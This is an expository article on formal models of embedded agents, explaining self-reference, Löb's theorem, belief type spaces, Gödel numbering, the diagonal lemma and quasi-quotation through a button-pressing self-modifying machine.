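# Truth and trust in formal models of agents that are part of their own environment

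## The task and the logic it requires

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Its hardware, its decisions and the decisions of its later versions all belong to that world. Most mathematical models of rational choice instead separate the agent from the world and let only actions and observations pass between them. Since the early 2010s, researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical accounts of what decision-makers are and how they should reason, have tried to build models without this separation. An agent in such a model needs beliefs about its own beliefs, and logicians have long known that this kind of self-reference can lead to paradox. The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is true exactly when it is not true. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski used sentences of this kind to establish limits on what a formal system can prove or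 define about itself. These limits matter for an embedded agent because it needs a notion of truth for its own statements and grounds for trusting the reasoning of its later versions.

### A machine and a button

Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes a simple machine that shows most of the difficulty. Its only goal is for a certain button to be pressed. On each of an endless series of days, numbered from 0, the machine either presses the button or does nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day. Pressing the button is worth 1, no matter how late, and never pressing it is worth 0. The lack of a deadline matters because, if there were a last day, the version running on that day would have to press the button, and every earlier version could work that out.

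By default, the machine presses. A second component, capable but not fully trusted, may suggest another action if it supplies a formal proof that the alternative does at least as well as the default. The machine takes the suggestion only if it can verify the proof. (The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.) Since pressing already earns the maximum, a proof in favour of waiting has to show that a press will come later.

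Press(n) means "the machine presses the button on day n", and Done(n) means "the machine presses the button on day n or later", that is, ∃k (k ≥ n ∧ Press(k)). On day n, the machine refrains from pressing the button only if it has a proof of Done(n+1).

An agent also chooses a successor when it waits, where a successor is a later version of the agent or another agent that it builds. In this model, an action determines both what the agent does to the outside world and its internal state afterwards. Keeping the old program is one such choice among many, and the agent has to justify it in the same way as a complete redesign.

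### The view from outside and the view from inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the usual picture of an agent with a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can model the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known formal agent of this type, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with short programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot appear in any of the environments it considers.

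Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the actions that maximise expected utility, so it trusts them by definition. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, whose model Fallenstein and Soares adapt, removed that assumption. They describe the agent by a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … and let the environment determine the probability ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁, …, πₜ) of what the agent will be at the next step. In this model, the button machine's future version is part of the world, just as the button is, and the current machine has to find out how that future version will behave. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even this model keeps something of the outside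 view, since it defines a good agent as the one that a designer outside the world would select. In the more recent *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the basic object is a "universe" that contains both agent and environment and covers the agent's own learning.

A machine cannot check tomorrow's version of itself just by simulating it, because that version would have to simulate the one after it, and so on without end. Nor can an agent compute in advance everything a more capable successor will do, since it would then already be as capable as the successor. In *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and conclude that an agent has to judge its successors in abstract terms. People do the same when they plan a drive through an unfamiliar city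 by choosing the route and leaving the steering for later. The article *Vingean reflection* adds that an agent should refer to its successor's actions only "inside of quantifiers", as in "whatever action it takes, it will have proved that action good".

Hardly any real system decides by proof, and the researchers at MIRI grant that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs entirely. They defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. Fallenstein and Soares add that logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world but suits the source code of an agent's later version fairly well. In related work on programming languages, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a program able to inspect and modify itself should attach a proof to each modification, so that others can establish properties of the whole system even while it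 changes.

### What the machine must be able to write down

To judge the option of waiting, the machine needs a language in which it can express four things.

- A description of the world with the machine in it. This includes the days, the button and the program that decides each day whether to press.
- Names for its own sentences. The program acts on proofs of particular sentences, so a description of the program has to mention those sentences as objects. The name of a sentence φ is its quotation, ⌜φ⌝.
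- The claim that a sentence is true. The machine may have to endorse sentences that it cannot repeat one by one, for example "every sentence in yesterday's log is true".
- The claim that what it or its successor proves is true. Suppose today's machine knows that tomorrow's version will either press or hold a proof of a later press. To conclude that a press will come, it must pass from "there is a proof of φ" to φ itself. The schema "if φ is provable in theory S, then φ" is the reflection principle for S, and it states trust in S formally.

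### Languages, theories and proofs

A formal language is a fixed stock of symbols with exact rules for combining them. Heck's *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (2022) uses the language of arithmetic, which has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "plus one", signs for addition, multiplication and "less than", and the usual logical signs. SS0 names the number 2. The string ∀x∃y(x = y + y) is a sentence that means, roughly, that every number is even. It is false but well formed, whereas ∃z(+¬x) is not a sentence. Arithmetic is relevant to a machine with a button because Gödel showed how to give every formula and every list of formulas a code number. With such a coding, facts about programs and proofs become facts about numbers.

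A theory is a set of axioms in a formal language together with everything provable from them. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has eight axioms in Heck's version, including that 0 is not the successor of any number and that no two different numbers have the same successor. Peano arithmetic adds induction, the principle that if something holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all numbers. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

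A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Here is a proof in Q that 2 (SS0) is not 1 (S0). If SS0 = S0, then S0 = 0, by the axiom that numbers with the same successor are equal. But S0 ≠ 0, by the axiom that 0 is not a successor. Hence SS0 ≠ S0.

A model of a theory is an interpretation of its symbols under which all the axioms are true. The natural numbers are a model of Q, but not the only one. Heck adds one object to them, Augustus Caesar, and makes him his own successor. With suitable rules for adding and multiplying Caesar, all eight axioms still hold. A provable sentence is true in every model, so Q cannot prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx), "nothing is its own successor".

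A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Q is consistent because it has a model, but adding the axiom S0 = 0 makes it inconsistent. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. If the button machine used such a theory, every suggestion would have a valid proof, so requiring a proof would not rule out any of them.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A sound theory proves only true statements, while a consistent theory may prove false ones. Take a theory with the axiom "a press comes on some day" and, separately for each day n, the axiom "no press comes on day n". A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of these could be true together, because the press could come on a day the set doesn't rule out. The theory is therefore consistent. But the axioms cannot all be true of the actual days 0, 1, 2, …, so the theory is not sound.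 A machine that relied on it could wait forever for a press it had proved would come. Consistency is therefore not enough for a theory that guides action.

All these definitions are statements about theories, which are easily confused with statements in a theory. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", which is a statement about T, made in the language people use to discuss T. For each particular number n, Q proves that n differs from n + 1. This is a true statement about Q, and it covers infinitely many theorems. But the single sentence ∀x(x ≠ Sx) is in the language of Q, and Q does not prove it, as the Caesar example shows.

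Coding connects the two levels. Since a computer can check proofs, there is an arithmetical formula Prf(y, x) that holds exactly when y is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code x. The formula ∃y Prf(y, x) is the provability predicate of T. The statement "the sentence with code ⌜φ⌝ has a proof in T" is usually written □φ. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that φ seems to occur inside □φ, but only the numeral for its code does. For example, let φ be SS0 ≠ S0 and let T be Q. The three-step argument above has a code number that makes □φ true, and Q can verify this by calculation. So Q proves both φ and □φ, which are different theorems.

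### What a theory cannot prove about itself

T's own language can now express the consistency of T as ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove ¬□⊥ if T is consistent, a computer can recognise its axioms, and it contains enough elementary arithmetic (Peano arithmetic is enough).

The consistency of a theory can still be known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem is about derivability in T itself, and that mathematicians can establish the consistency of many theories by other means. A person who accepts ZFC as sound may add its consistency as a new axiom, though the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including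 the one that asserts its consistency. The theorem also depends on how the provability predicate is worded, and holds for predicates that obey some natural conditions on how provability behaves. J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial predicate that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, it picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary predicate, yet the theory can prove its "consistency" in Rosser's terms.

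The machine runs into this problem when it has to trust its own future reasoning. Its designers have a short argument that its rule is safe. The machine either takes the default action or has a proof in T that the alternative is at least as good, and T is sound, so the machine never does worse than the default. The designers want the machine to apply the same argument to tomorrow's version of itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the desired reasoning roughly as "the successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so the successor's is too." To reason this way, the machine must assert in T that T itself is sound. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" for every φ, including 0 = 1. Since T also proves 0 ≠ 1, it proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in T, and so that T is consistent. By Gödel's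 second incompleteness theorem, T is then inconsistent. Löb's theorem of 1955 strengthens this result by showing that T can prove a single instance of "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only if it also proves φ.

### What would count as success

Fallenstein and Soares look for a way for an agent to reason about its successors that avoids two failures. If the reasoning is too powerful, it leads to contradictions, and the agent may then rewrite itself in obviously bad ways. If it is too weak, the agent cannot justify even obviously good rewrites. The agent's theory must therefore meet three criteria: it must be free of contradiction, let the agent approve obviously safe successors, and make the agent refuse obviously bad ones. "Obviously" has no formal definition here and refers to what a person can see from outside.

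In the button example, a successor is obviously bad if its program lacks the instruction to press, and so is a plan under which every version waits for the next. An obviously safe successor might keep the present rule and theory and only search for proofs faster. If the theory is sound, this faster copy will wait only when the button will be pressed later, and a person can see that without knowing which proofs the copy will find. A machine that reasons in ZFC cannot reproduce this judgement, because ZFC does not prove the reflection principle for itself. Adding that principle outright yields a contradiction, and even some consistent substitutes allow so much trust that each version leaves the press to the next and the button is never pressed.

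## Placing the agent inside its model of the world

The button machine has to describe a world that contains the machine, including what the machine believes on each day. Set theory can represent a belief as the set of worlds that the believer considers possible, where each world settles everything the model covers. This works well for a believer outside the worlds, but it fails once each world also has to settle what the believer believes.

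### More beliefs than states

Suppose the button has two states, "pressed" and "not pressed", and the machine has four internal states, m₁ to m₄. A world is one button state paired with one machine state, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 worlds. If a belief may be any set of worlds, there are 2⁸ = 256 beliefs, because the machine can allow or rule out each world. But the machine's belief depends on its internal state, and it has only four internal states, so at most 4 of the 256 beliefs can occur.

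A larger memory makes the mismatch worse. A machine with n states gives 2n worlds and 2²ⁿ beliefs, so ten states give 20 worlds and 1,048,576 beliefs. Infinite memory does not help either, because by Cantor's theorem no function from a set to its subsets reaches every subset, even if the set is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) gives the proof. Let f assign a subset of s to each member of s, and let c contain exactly those members x that do not belong to f(x). If c were f(a) for some a, then a would belong to c exactly when it did not, so f does not assign c to any member of s.

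For the machine, c is the set of worlds in which it wrongly rules out the world it is in. Suppose that in m₁ the machine rules out nothing, in m₂ it believes only that the button is pressed, in m₃ only that it is not, and in m₄ that the button is pressed and its own state is m₄. The machine is mistaken in three worlds: m₂ or m₄ with the button not pressed, and m₃ with the button pressed. No state carries the belief consisting of exactly these three worlds. Changing the beliefs assigned to the states can change the set of mistaken worlds, but still no state carries it.

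Demski and Garrabrant raise the separate problem that an agent smaller than its environment cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. More memory would at least ease that problem, but Cantor's argument applies however much memory the agent has. The only remedies are to drop the assumption that every set of worlds is a possible belief or to stop using sets of worlds.

### Beliefs as probability measures

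Game theorists faced a similar difficulty in the 1960s. If Ann does not know Bob's payoffs, she needs a belief about them, a belief about what Bob believes about hers, and so on without end. John Harsanyi, who blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress, replaced it with "types". A player's type fixes a single probability distribution over the facts of the game and the other player's type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universal Harsanyi type spaces* writes this for two players as a pair of functions, σ: M → Δ(S × N) and τ: N → Δ(S × M). Here S is the set of states of nature, M and N are the players' sets of types, and Δ(X) is the set of probability measures on X.

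A few types can encode an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) describes a game in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue, with at most two moves for Ann and one for Bob. Ann has a single type, and Bob has two, t and u. Ann is certain that Bob is of type u and will continue. If Bob is of type u, he assigns probability ½ each to Ann stopping and continuing at her second move. So Ann is certain that Bob is evenly divided about her second move, and every higher level of belief follows in the same way. Ann may be wrong, since Bob could be of type t.

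Three types leave out almost every belief the players could have. *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* (Mertens and Zamir, 1985) formally modeled the whole hierarchy and showed that it closes, so that no further level of beliefs lies outside it. *The bayesian formulation of incomplete information* (Heifetz, 1993) extended the construction to a much wider class of spaces of nature. In the resulting space, each type is a belief about nature and the other players' types, the circular arrangement that the naive model could not provide.

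Cantor's theorem does not rule this out, because a probability measure need not assign a probability to every set, and its values on a small family of sets can determine all its other values. For example, on the real line, the probabilities of intervals with rational endpoints determine the whole Borel measure. So there are only as many Borel probability measures on the line as there are real numbers, even though there are more sets of real numbers than real numbers.

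Under this restriction, some sets of worlds have no defined probability. The result depends on this, because Martin Meier proved that for one broad class of measures an all-inclusive space exists, but not if every subset must have a probability. The full space is also infinite, since even a single yes-or-no fact allows a continuum of degrees of belief. However, Mertens and Zamir show that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game that uses the full space.

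Type spaces have two further limitations as models of an embedded agent. First, they assign probabilities to sets of worlds, so two descriptions of the same set always have the same probability. The agent therefore can't be unsure about a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain program ever halts, even though it would be unsure about such facts when inspecting a successor's code. Second, they make self-knowledge trivial, because each player is certain of its own type by definition. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (Zhou, 2014) shows how much this matters. In a language with finitely many basic facts and finitely many grades of probability, the space of all consistent belief states is finite for one agent, but for two agents it has as many members as there are real numbers. The button machine is not certain what tomorrow's version will believe, so for this purpose tomorrow's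 version counts as a second agent.

### Worlds that contain themselves

A type is only a label for a belief. One might prefer a model in which the world literally contains the belief and the belief literally contains the world. If the machine is right about everything, the actual world is then w = ⟨pressed, b⟩ and the machine's belief is b = {w}. Ordinary set theory excludes such a w because its Foundation Axiom forbids an infinite sequence of sets in which each contains the next. Here b is a component of w and w is a member of b, so such a sequence could cycle through them forever.

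In 1983 Marco Forti and Furio Honsell studied an axiom that permits these sets, and Peter Aczel's 1988 book made it widely known as the Anti-Foundation Axiom. A graph here is a collection of points with arrows between them. A "decoration" of a graph assigns to each point the set of everything assigned to the points its arrows lead to. The axiom is that every graph has exactly one decoration. A single point with an arrow to itself then gives a set Ω with Ω = {Ω}, and a slightly larger graph gives w and b. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy used such sets in *The Liar* (1987) to model sentences about their own truth.

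Set theory with the new axiom is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory is, but the axiom affects which things count as different. If a modeller represents each day in an endless series by a set containing only the next day's set, every one of these sets is Ω, because assigning Ω to every day is a decoration and the axiom allows only one. To distinguish the days, the modeller has to add something to the sets, such as the days' numbers.

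The new axiom makes circular worlds possible, but there is still no set that equals the collection of all its subsets, because the proof of Cantor's theorem does not use Foundation. A model therefore also needs a limit on which sets of worlds count as beliefs. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, show that a limit on size is enough. For example, if a belief may allow only finitely many worlds, there is a model in which every permitted belief occurs. That model is infinite, so an agent in it must always rule out at least one world.

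### Descriptions in place of sets

An agent can also store a description of a set of worlds instead of the set itself. The sentence "the machine is mistaken today" takes up the same space however many worlds make it true. There are only as many sentences as natural numbers, so a machine with expandable memory has a distinct state for each one.

Fallenstein and Soares put almost everything the agent knows about its environment into a function EU(o, a), the expected utility of action a after observation o. The agent has only the function's definition, written in the language of set theory, and proves theorems about it. They do not assume that anyone ever computes the function for a particular o and a. The definition can mention the agent's own program because a program is a finite text.

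With infinitely many worlds, there are more sets of worlds than sentences, so most sets have no description. An agent may also have a definition but be unable to work out what follows from it. This limits the agent, but it is closer to the situation of an agent inspecting unfamiliar code than type spaces are, since they require the agent to be certain about mathematics.

The more serious difficulty arises when the language can describe the players' beliefs. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) first considers a language that cannot. Two players have infinitely many states each, and the language has at most countably many symbols, none of which refers to what the players consider possible. One can then choose the players' beliefs so that, for each non-empty set of one player's states that the language can describe, the other player has a state in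 which they consider exactly that set possible. This works because there are enough states for all the descriptions.

### A belief that Ann cannot have

Brandenburger and Keisler distinguish believing from assuming. A player's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their others. The paradox concerns this configuration of two players' beliefs: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

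This configuration is impossible because it leads to a contradiction whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. As Ann sees it, Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view his assumption is right, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not, then in her view his assumption is false, so she does believe it is wrong.

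The formal version needs only two relations. Ann and Bob each have a set of states, and in each state a player considers at least one of the other player's states possible. In state x, a player believes a set Y if every state the player considers possible is in Y, and assumes Y if those states are exactly the members of Y. Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob considers x impossible. D is the counterpart of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

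Suppose that some state x₀ of Ann's believes that Bob assumes D.

- If x₀ is in D, take any state y₀ of Bob's that x₀ considers possible. Since y₀ assumes D, it considers x₀ possible. But x₀ is in D, so y₀ does not.
- If x₀ is not in D, some state y₀ that x₀ considers possible also considers x₀ possible. Since y₀ assumes D, everything it considers possible is in D, and so x₀ is in D.

No such x₀ exists. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, for every non-empty set of one player's states that the language can describe, some state of the other player assumes that set. First-order logic, with "and", "not", "all" and "some", can describe D and also "Bob assumes D". In a complete model D is non-empty, which Brandenburger and Keisler derive from completeness for a few simpler statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing". Some state of Bob's would then assume D, and some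 state of Ann's would assume, and so believe, that he does. The proof has excluded that state of Ann's, so no model is complete for its own first-order language. The theorem holds even when the language has only countably many sentences, a case that Cantor's counting argument does not cover.

How much an agent loses by this depends on what it has to express. If the players only need to believe each statement, not assume it, there are models without gaps. It is enough for Ann to have, for each of Bob's states, a state in which she is certain of it, because she then believes every set that contains Bob's state. There are also models in which Ann can assume every set of Bob's states, as long as Bob doesn't need to be able to assume every set of hers. Complete models also exist for a language with "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes" but no "not". That language cannot describe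 D, though it can describe the set of Ann's states outside D.

Abramsky and Zvesper explain why negation matters. They link one of Ann's states to another if, in the first, she considers possible a state of Bob's in which he considers the second possible. This turns the two-player argument into Cantor's argument about a single set, and the same step works for longer chains of believers that lead back to the first. In each case the argument produces a statement that an operation such as "not" would have to leave unchanged. "Not" changes every truth value, so there is a contradiction, whereas operations built without negation always leave some value unchanged. Reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device, avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) derives a similar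 result without a loop of believers. It uses a variant of Yablo's paradox, which replaces the liar sentence with an endless list of sentences, each meaning that all the later ones are untrue.

A gap of this kind can matter even though nobody needs to hold every possible belief. Brandenburger and Keisler note that some results in game theory, including ones that support backward induction (reasoning from the last move to the first), rely on complete models, and that the proofs of these results have to restrict what the players can express. A theorist can then describe something about the players that they cannot assume themselves. A designer who restricts an embedded agent in this way can likewise describe something about the agent that it cannot assume, and has to check that the agent can still express what it needs to judge its successors.

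### Choosing the program from outside

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) avoids these problems by leaving beliefs out of the definition. Its model records only the agent's policy at each step. The policy is the agent's program together with its memory, and it is a string of bits like anything else in the world.

They reach the model in two stages. At first the agent proposes its next policy but the environment decides which policy it actually gets, so the environment can repair, alter or destroy it. An outside computer of unlimited power still runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring then let the environment do this computing as well. Proposal and outcome merge into one transition probability for the next policy, ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁). A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of policies, and weights γₜ with a finite sum determine how much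 each step counts. The value of a history is

V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ)],

where the sum runs over all possible next policies πₜ. The optimal initial policy π* is the π₁ with the highest value V(π₁) among those of at most l bits. The limit l stands for the longest program that the programmers are prepared to write, and later policies may be longer.

A version of the button task shows how the formula treats self-modification. Let the steps after the start have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and let utility be 1 at every step from the press onwards. A program that is sure to press at the first of these steps is worth 1. Now suppose an immediate attempt works with probability 0.4 and otherwise breaks the machine for good. Pressing at once is then worth 0.4. Another program first rewrites itself, and the new version presses one step later with probability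 0.9 and never presses otherwise. This program is worth 0.9 × (¼ + ⅛ + …) = 0.45, so the formula gives the rewrite a higher value. Delay lowers the value here, whereas in the original button machine a press is worth the same whenever it comes.

Orseau and Ring's example is a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed local rules. Utility is 1 while one part of the pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from elsewhere in the grid may destroy the heart, and the best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average. This pattern need not contain a representation of that goal. It may also drift across the grid or merge with its surroundings, so after the first step πₜ is only the part of the world used to compute utility.

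The formula ranks programs without describing how they think. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that an embedded agent which calculates the consequences of its own actions carries out a self-referential computation, because the calculation itself affects the world. They say that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely", since it computes the value of every candidate and selects the best. The selected program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which gives the higher value in its environment. The formula is a coherent definition of what the designers want, but applying it requires a way to evaluate V as well as ρ, which Orseau and Ring admit is poorly understood for the actual universe.

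Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving agent faces the designers' problem again each time it chooses its next version. It would have to estimate V from inside the world that ρ describes, and the candidates may include a successor more capable than itself. Orseau and Ring's formula does not determine what the agent may infer about that successor or which of its conclusions to accept. To study these questions, Fallenstein and Soares reduce the model to a single observation and a single action. In this reduced model, their agent needs proofs about the stored definition of EU before it leaves its default.

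## Quoting sentences and keeping the levels apart

The button machine needs names for its own sentences, but arithmetic has names only for numbers, so the usual method assigns each sentence a number.

### Sentences as numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes a coding based on Gödel's own. A stroke after a term means "plus one", so 0′ is the number 1, which Heck writes as S0. Each symbol has a number: 1 for 0, 2 for the stroke, 5 for =, 9 for ¬, 11 for the variable x₀, and so on. A string of symbols becomes a list of these numbers, and its code is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … raised to the numbers in the list, in order. The sentence 0 = 0 gives the list ⟨1, 5, 1⟩ and the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. A machine can recover the string from its code because a number has only one factorisation into primes. For example, 18 = 2¹ × 3² gives the list ⟨1,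 2⟩, which stands for 0′.

The quotation ⌜0 = 0⌝ is the numeral for 2,430, a 0 followed by 2,430 strokes. The language already has this numeral, so quotation adds no new symbols to it.

Operations on sentences become operations on numbers. Putting ¬ in front of 0 = 0 gives the list ⟨9, 1, 5, 1⟩, so negation takes 2430 to 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000. A computer can carry out such operations, and a theory with enough arithmetic can prove each result correct. Checking a proof is another such operation, but whether a sentence is provable depends on whether any of infinitely many candidates is a proof of it.

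Substitution makes self-reference possible. Let n̄ be the numeral for n, and let sub(c, n) be the code of the sentence that results when n̄ replaces the free variable in the formula with code c. (A variable is free if no "for all" or "there is" governs it.) The formula x₀ = 0 has the list ⟨11, 5, 1⟩ and the code 2,488,320. Replacing x₀ with 0 gives 0 = 0, so sub(2,488,320, 0) = 2430. Replacing x₀ with the numeral for the formula's own code gives the false sentence "2,488,320 = 0", which is about the formula it came from but not yet about itself.

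### The diagonal lemma

A sentence cannot refer to itself by containing the numeral for its own code. The numeral n̄ for a number n has n + 1 symbols, and in this coding every string has a code larger than its number of symbols. Any sentence that contains n̄ therefore has a code larger than n.

A sentence can still describe how to construct a text that turns out to be the sentence itself. The following English sentence does this: "is longer than five words when preceded by its own quotation" is longer than five words when preceded by its own quotation. It describes the result of putting a phrase after its own quotation, and that result is the sentence itself.

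The diagonal lemma does the same in arithmetic. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝), provided T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, such as Robinson arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* proves this in five steps.

1. Let Sub(x, y, z) be a formula of arithmetic that expresses sub(x, y) = z.
2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (Sub(x, x, y) ∧ F(y)). It means "inserting the numeral for x into formula number x gives a sentence whose code has property F".
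3. Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be B(k̄), that is, ∃y (Sub(k̄, k̄, y) ∧ F(y)).
4. Let m be the code of D. Since D is the result of inserting k̄ into formula number k, sub(k, k) = m. T can verify this calculation and prove that it has no other result: T ⊢ ∀y (Sub(k̄, k̄, y) ↔ y = m̄).
5. T can therefore replace Sub(k̄, k̄, y) in D with y = m̄, which gives T ⊢ D ↔ ∃y (y = m̄ ∧ F(y)). The right-hand side is equivalent to F(m̄), and m̄ is ⌜D⌝.

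For a harmless example, let F(x) be "x is even", or ∃z (x = z + z). The lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the code of D is even". In the coding above, every string has an even code because its first symbol contributes at least one factor of 2. So D is true, and T can prove it by checking the code. With "odd" in place of "even", the lemma gives a false sentence that T can refute.

Choosing "x has no proof in T" for F gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□⌜G⌝. If T proved G, then □⌜G⌝ would be true and G false, so T would have proved a false sentence. A sound T therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. The liar sentence would instead require a formula for "x is not true".

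### A program that obtains its own source code

A program that prints its own source code is known as a quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program. The template has a gap, marked %r, for a quoted string. The second line puts the template, in quotation marks, into its own gap and prints the result. (The characters \n start a new line, and %% prints as a single %.) The template is used twice, as the text to fill in and as the quoted string that fills it, just as k̄ occurs twice in Sub(k̄, k̄, y).

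A program can compute with its own source as well as print it. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. Let A be any program that takes a source text and a string w. Then there is a program R that, on input w, behaves like A on R's own source and w. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, constructs R as follows. Let F be a program that takes the source of any program M and outputs the source of a program with these instructions: "On input w, run M on M's source and call the output r. Then run A on r and w." Let R be the program whose source F outputs when given F's own source. R's instructions are then "On input w, run F on F's source and call the output r. Then run A on r and w." F outputs R's source when run on F's source, so r is R's source.

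*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives the argument in one line. If S(e, y) is the number of the program obtained from program e by fixing its first input as y, then the self-referring program has a number of the form S(e, e), which corresponds to sub(k, k) in the diagonal lemma. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* (Gaifman, 2006) derives both results from a single fixed-point theorem. It starts from the fact that functions can have names among the objects they apply to. For example, a formula about numbers has a number as its code.

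R does not start with a copy of its source, so it first has to compute one. After that it can use the copy for any purpose. One of Fenner's examples accepts its own source and rejects every other text. A button machine could check in the same way whether a proposed successor is an exact copy of itself, although the test would reject a program that behaves identically but has different text.

A program that has its own source code may still be unable to find out what it will do. Fenner considers a program that runs itself on the empty input and then gives the opposite answer. Each run has to wait for another run of the same program, so none answers. A second program searches for a proof, in some theory, that it will run forever on the empty input, and stops if it finds one. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists, since finding it would make the program stop. The statement that the program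 runs forever is therefore true but unprovable in the theory, like the sentence G.

### Using a sentence, naming it, and naming a name

Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses a name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name. In the button machine's language there are four expressions to keep apart:

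- Press(3) is a sentence about the button on day 3.
- ⌜Press(3)⌝ is a numeral that names this sentence. It is neither true nor false.
- □⌜Press(3)⌝ is a sentence about proofs of Press(3). The common shorthand □Press(3) leaves out the corners.
- ⌜□⌜Press(3)⌝⌝ is a numeral that names a sentence containing a name. Today's machine needs it to consider whether tomorrow's version can prove that some sentence is provable.

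Each layer of quotation makes the codes enormously larger. The numeral ⌜0 = 0⌝ has 2,431 symbols, and its own code has more than 18,000 digits. Prime-power codes are therefore useful for theorems but not for working software. *Incorporating Quotation and Evaluation Into Church's Type Theory* (Farmer, 2016) instead has a quotation denote a tree that shows how an expression is built from its parts, and a special constructor marks each further layer of quotation.

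Two steps that are valid elsewhere are not valid inside a quotation. First, a term cannot be replaced with another that has the same meaning. "Bachelor" has eight letters, but "unmarried man" does not. Likewise, 0′ + 0′ = 0″ and 0″ = 0″ are both true, but they are different sentences with different codes. Second, a quantifier outside the quotation cannot bind a variable inside it. A quoted x is just a letter, so "for some x, 'x' has eight letters" does not mean that some word has eight letters.

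### Putting values into a quotation

The button machine needs a way around the second restriction. It runs the same program every day, but on day 7 it looks for a proof of Done(8) and on day 8 for a proof of Done(9), so the program has to put the right number into the quotation. It can do this with quasi-quotation, introduced by W. V. O. Quine in 1940, which replaces some parts of an expression with their values before quoting it.

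Fallenstein and Soares use an overbar to put the numeral for a number inside a quotation. If m = 2 and n = 1, then ⌜m̄ > n̄⌝ is the quotation of S(S(0)) > S(0). Without the bars, ⌜m > n⌝ is the quotation of a formula containing the letters m and n. The bar also works for a variable with no fixed value. The formula ∀n □⌜φ(n̄)⌝ means that, for every number n, the sentence with code sub(⌜φ(x)⌝, n) has a proof. The quantifier binds an input to the function sub, not a letter inside a quotation.

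Farmer's logic marks gaps with floor brackets. If B has the value ⌜C⌝, then ⌜¬(A ∧ ⌊B⌋)⌝ equals ⌜¬(A ∧ C)⌝. The floor brackets insert the expression that a value represents, whereas the overbar inserts a name for the value. If v is 2430, the code of 0 = 0, the overbar inserts the numeral for 2430, while the counterpart of Farmer's brackets would insert the sentence 0 = 0.

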